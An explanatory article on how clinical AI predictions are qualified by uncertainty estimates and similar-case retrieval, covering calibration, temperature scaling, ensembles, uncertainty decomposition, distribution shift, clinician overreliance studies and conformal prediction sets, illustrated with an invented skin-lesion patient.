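# Uncertainty estimates and similar-case retrieval as explanations of clinical AI predictions

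## Two ways to qualify a medical prediction, and how to tell whether they help

A clinical AI system takes information about a patient, such as a photograph, a scan or a set of blood results, and predicts a diagnosis or the chance of a future event. Some predictions are wrong, and clinicians need a way to tell which. Developers offer two kinds of help. An uncertainty estimate measures how far a particular prediction may be wrong. Similar-case retrieval finds past patients with known diagnoses who resemble the present one and shows them beside the prediction. Both usually come under explainable AI, research that tries to let people scrutinize the output of complex models. Either method can be technically sound and still leave clinicians following the same bad advice, so its technical quality and its effect on clinicians need separate evidence.

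### What the word "melanoma" leaves out

A hypothetical 58-year-old man has a dark, uneven spot on his upper back. His doctor photographs it through a dermatoscope (a lit magnifier for examining skin) and gives the image to a classifier, a program that assigns its input to one of a fixed set of categories. The classifier returns a number for each possible diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | Number | Nature |
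|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.55 | malignant, the deadliest skin cancer |
| Naevus | 0.30 | benign, an ordinary mole |
| Benign keratosis | 0.10 | benign |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.05 | malignant |

The screen shows the answer with the highest number, "melanoma". That number, 0.55, is the confidence score, which people usually read as the probability that the answer is right.

The classifier here learns from images that already carry a diagnosis. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes a public collection suitable for training, with 10,015 images in seven categories from a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. (For the invented patient, the probabilities of the other three categories round to zero.) The categories are uneven in size, with 6,705 images of naevi, 1,113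 of melanomas and 514 of basal cell carcinomas.

If the doctor sees only the predicted diagnosis, she cannot tell a score of 0.55 from one of 0.99, since both produce the same answer. She also does not learn that a harmless mole ranked second, or that the two benign diagnoses have a combined score of 0.40. The other cancer on the list matters too, because doctors may treat melanoma and basal cell carcinoma differently and on a different timetable.

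Showing her the four numbers would fix that, but it would not tell her whether the training data included lesions like this one. Tschandl and colleagues left out blurred images, lesions without pigment and cases in which the pathologist could not settle on a diagnosis. These exclusions make sense for a benchmark, but they also remove much of what makes diagnosis hard in a clinic. And because the numbers have to add up to one across the seven categories on the list, a lesion of any other kind still receives one of those seven names. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia et al., 2022) reports that the 25 best algorithms in a 2019 competition labelled as malignant 47.1% of the images from categories absent from their training data.

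An unlisted disease is one instance of distribution shift, a difference between the patients or equipment behind the training data and those the model meets in use. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* points out that shift can build up over time in one hospital or occur all at once when a model moves to another. A new scanner or a change in the disease can cause it. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there was a vaccine and would dangerously overestimate the risk afterwards. The problem is common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% lost accuracy on external data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing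 and 1 is perfect. The Queensland images show skin with severe chronic sun damage, and the Viennese ones come largely from people at high risk of melanoma. If the man with the spot fits neither description, the doctor has some reason to discount the model's answer, but her screen doesn't show this.

### How sure, and like what?

An uncertainty estimate addresses one of the doctor's questions, namely how certain the model's prediction is for this patient. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two hypothetical patients who both receive the prediction "no cancer". The model assigns nearly all the probability to that answer for the first patient but spreads it over the alternatives for the second. A doctor who treats the two predictions alike will rely too much on the second or too little on the first. The simplest uncertainty estimate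 is the confidence score. Others are meant to separate uncertainty due to the case itself, such as a blurred image, from uncertainty due to a shortage of similar cases in the training data. All of them depend on calibration, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency.

Retrieval instead finds the known cases that the new one most resembles. A neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the case inside the network. Similar cases should have similar lists, so a computer can measure the distance between the new embedding and every stored one and display the closest cases. For the man with the spot, the five nearest might be three melanomas and two naevi, each shown with its photograph and pathology result. The doctor can then compare the photographs with his lesion herself. If the two naevi look far more like it than the melanomas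 do, she has a reason to doubt the AI's answer that a percentage could not have given her.

The weak point of similar-case retrieval is how the algorithm measures similarity. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) studied pathologists searching for comparable tissue images, a task in which an image can be close by the algorithm's measure and still irrelevant to the diagnosis.

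### Heat maps, and whether a number explains anything

Much of the explanation in imaging software instead shows clinicians which parts of the input mattered. A heat map, or saliency map, colours the regions of an image that most influenced the prediction. Feature attribution does the same for separate inputs, showing how much age or a laboratory value contributed to a risk score. On the photograph of the man's back, a heat map might highlight the dark edge of the lesion, which would suggest that the classifier had not relied on a stray hair. But the map could look much the same at a score of 0.55 as at 0.95, and it would not show the doctor whether other lesions with such an edge turned out to be melanomas.

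She also can't be sure that the map reflects the model at all. A review for radiologists, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues progressively replaced a model's learned parameters with random values. Several widely used methods still produced similar heat maps, apparently because the maps followed edges and textures in the picture. Even an informative map may not help. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians X-ray cases with predictions from AI models, some of them deliberately biased. One, for instance, was biased towards predicting pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The heat maps for the biased models plainly highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models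 reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of around 73%, and the heat maps did not help them recover.

Whether an uncertainty estimate counts as an explanation is open to dispute. The ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians whom Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed for *What Clinicians Want* saw a certainty score as "a sort of explanation" that complements the result. One objection is that a score gives no reason for the prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* therefore classes uncertainty as a complement to explanation, and gives the example of a pathology report that consists of the words "Malignant, confidence: 94%". Fan (2025) argues in *Position Paper* that methods that show why a model gave an answer do not show how reliable the answer is, and that uncertainty methods do not identify the source of the doubt.

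The objectors are right that a score such as 0.55 is not an explanation in the strict sense, because it gives no reason for the prediction. But doctors want reasons mainly to help them judge whether the prediction is correct, and Bhatt and colleagues observe that an account of a model's behaviour may not be enough for that. A calibrated score directly estimates how likely the prediction is to be correct.

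Similar cases fit the term "explanation" better than uncertainty estimates do. *Artificial intelligence explainability* traces the idea to the way people justify decisions by pointing to comparable situations, as judges do with precedent. The clinicians in Toronto thought past cases were valuable for reaching a diagnosis but less so when time is short, and they warned that patients with the same outcome may have reached it for very different reasons. An ordinary classifier also does not use the stored cases when it computes a prediction, so the most similar cases provide evidence about the patient and only indirectly about the model.

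### Counting the cases where the AI is wrong

Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong. It stems from automation bias, a tendency researchers first described in aviation. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. Heavy workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system make such errors more likely. Experience protects against them only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% correctly when it was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

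A gap of that kind is alarming, but it may come only partly from good advice raising accuracy and bad advice lowering it. The cases the AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. Separating these effects requires measuring the clinicians' accuracy on the same cases without the AI. The test then compares aided with unaided accuracy, separately for the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong.

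Take 100 skin lesions, of which the AI diagnoses 80 correctly. The figures are invented.

| Correct diagnoses by clinicians | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 (75%) | 14 (70%) | 74 |
| With AI | 74 (92.5%) | 8 (40%) | 82 |

Overall accuracy rises by eight points, and the aided clinicians outperform the AI alone, which scores 80. But on the 20 lesions where the patient most needed a second opinion, their correct diagnoses fall from 14 to 8.

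The overall figure also depends on how often the AI happens to be right. Write *p* for that share, *G* for the gain in accuracy on AI-right cases and *L* for the loss on AI-wrong ones. Then

overall change = *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Here *G* is 17.5 points and *L* is 30, so with *p* at 0.8 the change is 14 − 6 = 8 points. If distribution shift, such as a clinic's switch to a new camera, lowers the AI's accuracy while clinicians respond to it as before, the benefit shrinks. It disappears when *p* falls to *L*/(*G* + *L*), about 0.63, and below that the tool does harm. Experimenters choose *p*, so the same arithmetic is a reason to distrust headline accuracy in experiments. In the trial behind *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis in exactly eight of 16 written cases.

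That trial got its unaided figures by randomly assigning 22 physicians to work with or without the list. The alternative is to record each person's answer before and after the advice, which shows more about the mechanism. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* did this in radiography. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes whether people who were initially right keep or abandon their answer after wrong advice, and whether people who were initially wrong accept or reject correct advice. It defines overreliance more narrowly than usual, counting only people who gave up a correct answer. Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, which also harms patients. A doctor who ignored the AI would lose no correct diagnoses on the 20 lesions it got wrong, but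 would miss out on 14 extra correct diagnoses on the other 80.

Testing an uncertainty estimate or a set of similar cases also requires comparing clinicians who see the AI's answer with that addition to clinicians who see the answer alone. Suppose that with a confidence score, clinicians correctly diagnose 11 of the 20 lesions the AI gets wrong, up from 8 with the answer alone but still below the 14 they diagnosed without the AI. A study needs both comparisons to show that the score helped and that clinicians still did better on these lesions without the AI. It should also check the gain on the 80 lesions the AI gets right, because a display that makes clinicians doubt every answer would also protect them from the AI's errors.

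### Trust, satisfaction and speed

Many studies ask clinicians whether they trust a system or like using it, but the answers don't show whether it improves their decisions. With the search tools in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making*, pathologists trusted the algorithm more and preferred the new interface, but the paper reports only that this came "without a loss in diagnostic accuracy", not that accuracy improved. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants who classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI made an average of 2.21 errors on the ten samples it got wrong, compared with 0.69 for people without AI. AI users who made more of these errors tended to rate the AI as more helpful. Clinicians' confidence is also a poor guide. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, they felt somewhat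 more confident with AI support (a difference of borderline statistical significance), but their confidence did not depend on whether the AI was correct.

Agreement with the AI has the same defect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a high rate of agreement does not show what people did when they and the AI differed. Reading time is also ambiguous. A doctor may read faster because the display made the case clearer or because they stopped looking.

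The test has limits. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, complain that experiments force clinicians to accept or reject a diagnosis, when in practice they take part of the advice or order a test because of it. Wrong advice can still lead to a good outcome if it prompts the right investigation. For the man with the spot, a mistaken "melanoma" would probably lead to a biopsy that corrected the mistake and left a small scar, while a mistaken "naevus" might send him home with a cancer. Accuracy alone counts these errors equally, so a study of skin lesions should also report how many cancers the clinicians missed among the cases the AI got wrong.

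## How a model's uncertainty is estimated and calibrated

### From raw outputs to a percentage

The 0.55 beside "melanoma" on the doctor's screen comes from a short calculation. The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number for each diagnosis, which engineers call a logit. Logits can be of any size, including negative. The softmax formula turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

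*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ₖ is the logit for diagnosis *k*, and the sum is over all the diagnoses. Suppose the logits for the photograph of the man's back are 2.40 for melanoma, 1.79 for naevus, 0.69 for benign keratosis and 0 for basal cell carcinoma. This example omits the other three categories. The exponentials are about 11, 6, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 20, gives 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05.

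This formula does not check whether the answer is right. The result depends only on the differences between the logits, so adding 10 to all four doesn't change any probability. A photograph with strong evidence for every diagnosis can therefore get the same probabilities as one with weak evidence for every diagnosis. In an example from *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), a network that has learned to separate two categories fits a curve through its training examples, and the curve keeps rising beyond the last one. Softmax converts the resulting large value into a probability of 1, even though no training case is nearby.

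Training also pushes scores up. Developers usually train a classifier by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct diagnosis. A training image given a probability of 0.90 for the correct diagnosis adds 0.105 to this loss, and one given 0.99 adds only 0.010. So even when a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, pulling the logits further apart still lowers the loss. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this on a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

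### When 80% means 65%

A model is calibrated if, for every value *p*, a fraction *p* of its predictions with confidence score *p* are correct. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.80 probability of having a disease, and 65 of them have it. The model is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and a doctor who takes its 0.80 at face value would overestimate the risk, which is about two in three. If 90 of the patients had the disease, the model would be underconfident.

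A reliability diagram shows this for the whole range of scores. The developer sorts predictions into bins by score and plots the share that were right in each bin against the average score there. A calibrated model gives points along the diagonal, whereas the 100 patients above give a point 15 points below it. Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its number of patients:

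ECE = Σ (patients in bin / all patients) × |share right − average score|

With two more invented bins, the calculation looks like this.

| Average score | Patients | Right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 55 (55%) | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 65 (65%) | 15 points | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 276 (92%) | 3 points | 1.8 |
| All | 500 | 396 | | ECE = 5.8 points |

Even with an ECE of 5.8 points, one patient in five got a score that was 15 points too high. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest single gap, which is 15 points here. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so a model that overstates every risk can score the same as one that understates them. It also depends on where the developer draws the boundaries between bins, and it is unstable on small test sets, as Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point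 out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the true answer. It needs no bins, but it mixes calibration with accuracy.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that large networks did badly by this measure. On the benchmark with 100 categories, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%. Most of their networks fell between 4% and 10%. They linked the problem to network size and to the declining use of regularisation (techniques that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely), but did not claim that these caused it.

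### Dividing by a temperature

Temperature scaling, the best-known method for correcting miscalibrated probabilities and one of the simplest, divides every logit by the same positive number *T* before the softmax step. The developer chooses the *T* that gives the lowest loss on cases with known diagnoses that were not used in training. A *T* above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a *T* below 1 does the opposite. The best value is typically above 1 because deep networks are commonly overconfident, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024).

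Setting *T* = 2 halves the four logits for the man's lesion, and the probabilities become 0.41, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.12. Melanoma still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin. On the 110-layer network, this single parameter cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Another method, which used a matrix of parameters, raised it to 25.5% because it overfitted the small set of cases used for the correction.

Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the diagnosis and the model's accuracy stay the same. With only two possible diagnoses, the ranking of patients also stays the same, because each patient's score depends only on the difference between two logits, and dividing all the differences by the same number keeps them in order. A wrong answer that scored higher than a right one before the correction therefore still does afterwards.

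With three or more diagnoses, temperature scaling can occasionally change how patients rank by top score. For example, one lesion might have a score of 0.60 for its first diagnosis and 0.20 for each of two others, while a second has 0.58 for its first diagnosis and almost all the rest for one alternative. At *T* = 2 their top scores become 0.46 and 0.54, so the order reverses. But temperature scaling cannot identify which of the two predictions is wrong, so any improvement in the ranking is a side effect.

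### Asking several networks

A corrected score still comes from one network, and another network trained just as well on the same images might have given the man's lesion 0.30 or 0.85. Two popular methods estimate how much the score would vary between such networks.

Monte Carlo dropout gets its variation from a single network. Many networks train with dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal units to zero each time it processes an example and so discourages overfitting. Developers normally switch dropout off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and proceed as follows:

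1. Run the photograph through the network with a random selection of units at zero, and record the probabilities.
2. Repeat this many times, with a fresh random selection each time.
3. Average the recorded probabilities to get the prediction, and use their spread as the uncertainty estimate.

This procedure provably approximates a Bayesian model, which uses a distribution of plausible parameter values instead of a single set. It is practical because any network already trained with dropout can use it without retraining.

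A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five networks by default. Each network starts from different random parameter values and sees the same training images in a different random order. An older technique trains each network on a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and the technique gave worse results in the paper's experiments. The five networks tend to give similar answers on images like those in the training set. Training does not force them to agree on unfamiliar images, so differences between their answers can serve as a warning. A five-network ensemble requires training five networks and running all five for every patient.

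On general benchmarks, the ensembles matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout. The advantage looks smaller in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, a medical comparison by Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026). Their network analyses MRI scans of gliomas, a group of aggressive brain tumours, to outline the tumour and predict its grade and two genetic markers that guide treatment. They trained it on 1,466 cases and tested it on 236 from separate collections. Ensembles and dropout were about equally useful, and neither was consistently best across tasks and measures. The dropout version was best calibrated when a moderate share of units was set to zero, so the probability a neurosurgeon sees depends partly on how engineers set that share.

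### Two lesions at 0.5

With several sets of probabilities for one patient, it becomes possible to ask where the uncertainty comes from. The standard method uses entropy, a measure of how evenly probability spreads over the possible answers:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

Entropy is 0 when one diagnosis has all the probability, and 1 bit when two diagnoses have half each. The method then defines three quantities:

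- total uncertainty = the entropy of the averaged probabilities
- data uncertainty = the average of the networks' separate entropies
- model uncertainty = total uncertainty − data uncertainty

Consider two lesions, each of which could be a melanoma or a mole, and an ensemble of four networks.

| | Lesion A | Lesion B |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma probability from each network | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 |
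| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Data uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Model uncertainty | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

For lesion B, each network's output has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, because 0.95 and 0.05 are both close to certainty. The remaining 0.71 bits come from the disagreement between networks. A screen that displayed the average would show the doctor 0.5 for both lesions.

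In principle she should respond differently. For lesion A, all four networks gave roughly even odds, so a fifth would probably do the same. The photograph seems not to settle the matter, so she needs another test, such as a biopsy. *Deep learning-based uncertainty quantification for quality assurance in hepatobiliary imaging-based techniques* (Singh, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests additional scans or a specialist's opinion when uncertainty is high in liver imaging. She may also have the missing information already. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) notes that people who use a decision-support system often know things about the case that the model does not; for example, the man can tell her whether the spot has grown.

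For lesion B, the doctor should disregard the 0.5 and judge the lesion as she would without the tool. Networks with the same training reached opposite and nearly certain conclusions, which suggests that the training images were inadequate for this lesion. *MedFormer-UR* (2026) lists small datasets, rare diseases, and changes of scanner or institution as the usual causes of this problem in medical imaging. If a patient came from a population missing from the training data, Fan would classify the uncertainty as a third kind, distributional uncertainty, which has no separate term in the entropy formula.

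### Can the two parts be told apart?

This advice depends on the formula attributing uncertainty to the right source, but a good deal of evidence suggests that it often does not.

Part of the criticism is theoretical. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues identified several ways the entropy measures behave incoherently. One, as *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) summarises it, is that model uncertainty does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. Four networks whose predictions are spread evenly over the whole range, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, seem at least as ignorant as the four that judged lesion B. Yet the formula gives them about 0.25 bits of model uncertainty, compared with 0.71 for lesion B.

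Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found a further problem with small ensembles. When their predictions are confident enough, data uncertainty has to exceed model uncertainty, whatever the real cause. Suppose three of four networks give a lesion no chance of being a melanoma and the fourth gives it 0.2. The average is 0.05 and the total uncertainty is 0.29 bits, of which the formula assigns 0.18 to the data and 0.11 to the model. All of the uncertainty comes from one network's differing prediction, but the formula attributes most of it to the photograph. Their proof for two categories implies that no four outputs with the same average could give the model a larger share.

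Large networks make many confident predictions, so they often run into this limit. In experiments on standard non-medical images, the model part shrank to about 20% of the total for the largest networks. Adding networks to the ensemble raised the model part but required more computation. Christensen and colleagues do not claim that their limit is the only reason for the shrinkage. Another proposed reason is that a very large network already behaves internally like an average of many smaller ones, so its copies' predictions differ less.

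Tests on images gave similar results. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found the estimates of model and data uncertainty so strongly correlated that they hardly measured different things. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* reports slightly better results for deep ensembles, whose estimate of model uncertainty behaved as intended on ImageNet, although their estimate of data uncertainty did not. Christensen and colleagues also cite work in which measures of model uncertainty picked up disagreement between the people who labelled the images, which is supposed to count as data uncertainty.

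Mosquera Rojas and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates helped to detect wrong predictions on the glioma scans, but that the separate parts of the uncertainty were not consistently better at this than the total.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) argues that people using medical imaging models need to know why a model is uncertain, not only that it is. This is a reasonable case for separating uncertainty by cause, but it doesn't show that current estimates can do so reliably. Total uncertainty has some support as a warning sign. The evidence does not support a screen that tells the doctor to order a test for lesion A and to ignore the model for lesion B.

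### Calibrated scores that find no errors

Calibration measures whether a model's uncertainty estimates are right on average. Discrimination here measures whether the model assigns more uncertainty to its wrong answers than to its right ones. A model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

Two hypothetical models each classify 80 of 100 lesions correctly. The first gives every prediction a score of 0.80, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its scores can't help anyone find the 20 errors. The second gives 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones. Its average score is 0.988 against an accuracy of 0.80, a calibration error of almost 19 points, but sorting the lesions by score would put all 20 errors at the bottom. With enough labelled cases, a developer could learn that a score of 0.98 from this model means the answer is almost certainly wrong.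 Reinterpreting the first model's scores in this way can't identify its errors, because all its scores are the same.

A common way to measure discrimination is to sort the test cases by uncertainty, remove the least certain ones step by step, and record the error rate among those that remain. The tutorial *UQMIA* (2026) explains that the area under the resulting curve summarises the ranking without depending on a particular cut-off. Removing the 20 least certain lesions lowers the second model's error rate from 20% to zero but leaves the first model's at about 20%. Discrimination is the property that matters if a clinic wants to withhold or refer uncertain predictions. Another measure of it is the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one.

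An uncertainty score can rank predictions usefully even when the model is not very good. Singh and colleagues describe a liver-imaging network by Lambert and colleagues that outlined the whole liver well, with an overlap score of 0.94 out of 1, but scored only 0.57 for individual lesions. Its confidence score for each lesion was still particularly effective at separating real lesions from false alarms. More elaborate scores do not always rank better. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues built a "trust score" that combined uncertainty about the tumour's outline with uncertainty about its type, and it did not consistently outperform uncertainty about type alone.

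So a hospital cannot judge from a low ECE in a product's documentation whether the score will flag mistakes. It also needs a measure of discrimination, and both should be measured on patients like its own.

### The same score in another hospital

When developers fit a temperature, they assume that future patients will resemble those in the fitting data. If the patients differ, a well-calibrated score can become badly miscalibrated even though the network has not changed.

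The simplest example of this mechanism is a difference in how common a disease is. In Tschandl and colleagues' skin-image collection, about one image in nine shows a melanoma, so the odds before seeing the image are 1 to 8. If a model is calibrated on that collection, a score of 0.55 means that the image raised the odds by a factor of nearly 10. In a clinic where one dark spot in 100 is a melanoma but the lesions otherwise look the same, multiplying the odds of 1 to 99 by that factor gives a probability of about 0.09, yet the screen would still show 0.55. A clinic that knew its own melanoma rate could correct for this, but a new camera or an unfamiliar kind of patient also changes the images, which has no equally simple correction.

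*MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage in more than 1,638 experiments on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. The experiments tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text and then need only a few labelled examples for a new task. The table gives some of the results for models with no added calibration method. "Familiar" test images come from the same source as the training examples, and "shifted" images come from other sources.

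| Model and task | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, shifted | ECE, familiar | ECE, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, retina | 69.2% | 32.9% | 4.4% | 33.7% |
| BioMedCLIP, retina | 67.5% | 59.5% | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| QuiltNet, tissue slides | 86.7% | 46.5% | 6.2% | 28.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, chest X-ray | 73.6% | 74.6% | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| MedCLIP, chest X-ray | 65.8% | 79.2% | 24.0% | 29.0% |

CLIP is a general model, and the other three were trained on medical or pathology images. This specialised training generally helped, but MedCLIP was badly calibrated even on familiar X-rays. It also became more accurate on the shifted images while its calibration got worse, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem.

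The ranking of calibration methods also failed to carry over to shifted images. For each model, Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked the methods by ECE on familiar images and compared that ranking with the one on shifted images. Across 30 comparisons, the average correlation was −0.06, and none was significantly positive. A hospital can therefore infer almost nothing from a developer's own data about which method will work best on its patients. Sharifdeen and colleagues' own method had the lowest ECE in ten of 12 settings on familiar images but in only four of 12 after the shift. ECE varied even when the same model was retrained from a different random start, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points in one retinal model.

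Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical (mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides). Models that started from a large pretrained network were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and averaging three models helped with every calibration method they used. Applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging gave ensembles the best results under shift.

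For a single model, calibration under shift improved when unrelated pictures of textures, about 10% as many as the ordinary images, were added to the set used to fit the temperature. This worked even for X-rays. A likely explanation is that the model is overconfident about the textures too, so the fit lowers its confidence on all images. That would also explain why the same models were sometimes markedly worse calibrated on familiar images. Developers who calibrate a model for hospitals it hasn't seen may therefore have to accept less accurate scores at the hospital it was developed for. With ensembles, adding the textures often worsened calibration under shift as well.

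Differences between groups of patients can also cause miscalibration within one hospital, and an overall ECE may hide it completely. Suppose 100 patients receive a score of 0.80 and the model is correct for 80 of them. If 50 of the patients are under 60 and the model is correct for 45 of those, it is correct for only 35 of the 50 older patients. The score is then 10 points too low for the younger group and 10 points too high for the older one, but the bin shows no gap. Detecting this requires measuring calibration separately for each group. The main results of *MVC-Bench* compare datasets and models, not patients of different age, sex or skin tone. In Roschewitz and colleagues' chest X-ray and retinal tests, the patient population changed together with the scanner and the frequency of disease, so their effects cannot be separated. These large benchmarks therefore leave open how well calibration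 holds for particular groups of patients.

### Wrong at 0.98

A perfectly calibrated model would still make some errors. If it gives 1,000 lesions a score of 0.98, about 20 of those predictions will be wrong, but they will have the same score as the correct ones. Presenting that score as a coloured bar, a percentage or a phrase such as "very likely" cannot show the doctor which predictions are wrong. Temperature scaling might lower the score to 0.93, but in a two-way diagnosis it would lower it equally for correct and wrong predictions.

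Ensembles catch confident errors only when the networks disagree, so they miss errors that all the networks share. For example, five networks trained on the skin-image collection, which has no unpigmented lesions, could all give a pale melanoma a high score for something harmless. Total uncertainty, including both its data and model parts, would then be close to zero. Biased training data has the same effect. If one network learns from the images to link old age with pneumonia, as in the University of Michigan study, the other four will probably learn the same rule.

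To catch such a case, the doctor needs information that isn't in the score, which could come from her own examination, a biopsy, or a measure of how far the image lies from every stored case. Developers can at least tell her how common the problem is. Alongside the ECE, they can report how many of the model's wrong answers in testing had a score above 0.9, and which diseases those patients had.

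## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

A doctor who cannot rely on a percentage might do better with a short list of diagnoses. Conformal prediction produces such a list, called a prediction set, designed to contain the true diagnosis in a chosen share of cases (the coverage). The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, because the method uses them only to decide which diagnoses go on the list and sets the cut-off using cases whose diagnoses are already known.

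### Finding the threshold

A common version for classifiers, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set: *n* cases with known diagnoses that the developer kept out of training. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Give each calibration case a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model gave the truth little probability.
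2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up. This is the threshold.
3. For a new patient, calculate 1 minus the probability of every possible diagnosis, and keep each diagnosis whose result is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose that score is 0.80. For the man with the spot, melanoma scores 0.45, naevus 0.70, benign keratosis 0.90 and basal cell carcinoma 0.95. His prediction set contains melanoma and naevus, because only their scores are below the threshold.

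Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain why this works. The key assumption is that the new patient and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. The score of the man's true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet, is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among his own case and the 99 others. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, his true diagnosis is in the set. In general,

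Pr(true diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

*A Conformalized Learning of a Prediction Set* (Hirsch and Goldberger, 2024) also gives an upper limit on coverage of 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), which is 91% here. The argument does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. A poor classifier gets the same coverage with longer lists, and a list of every possible diagnosis would always contain the right one. High coverage is therefore evidence of a good model only if the lists are also short.

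### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee is an average over the patients who might come next and over the calibration cases the developer might have collected. It doesn't mean this man has a 90% chance of having a melanoma or a naevus. Suppose two-thirds of patients get a list with one diagnosis, which is right for 95% of them, and the rest get two diagnoses, which include the right one for 80%. The average is 90%, but this man's list has two diagnoses, so he is in the group with 80% coverage. Hullman and colleagues note that medical papers occasionally call such sets "personalized" measures of uncertainty, which is a mistake. No method can guarantee coverage for each patient without assumptions about how the data arise. Hirsch and Goldberger trained a second network to compute a separate threshold for every image, but their guarantee is still an average over patients.

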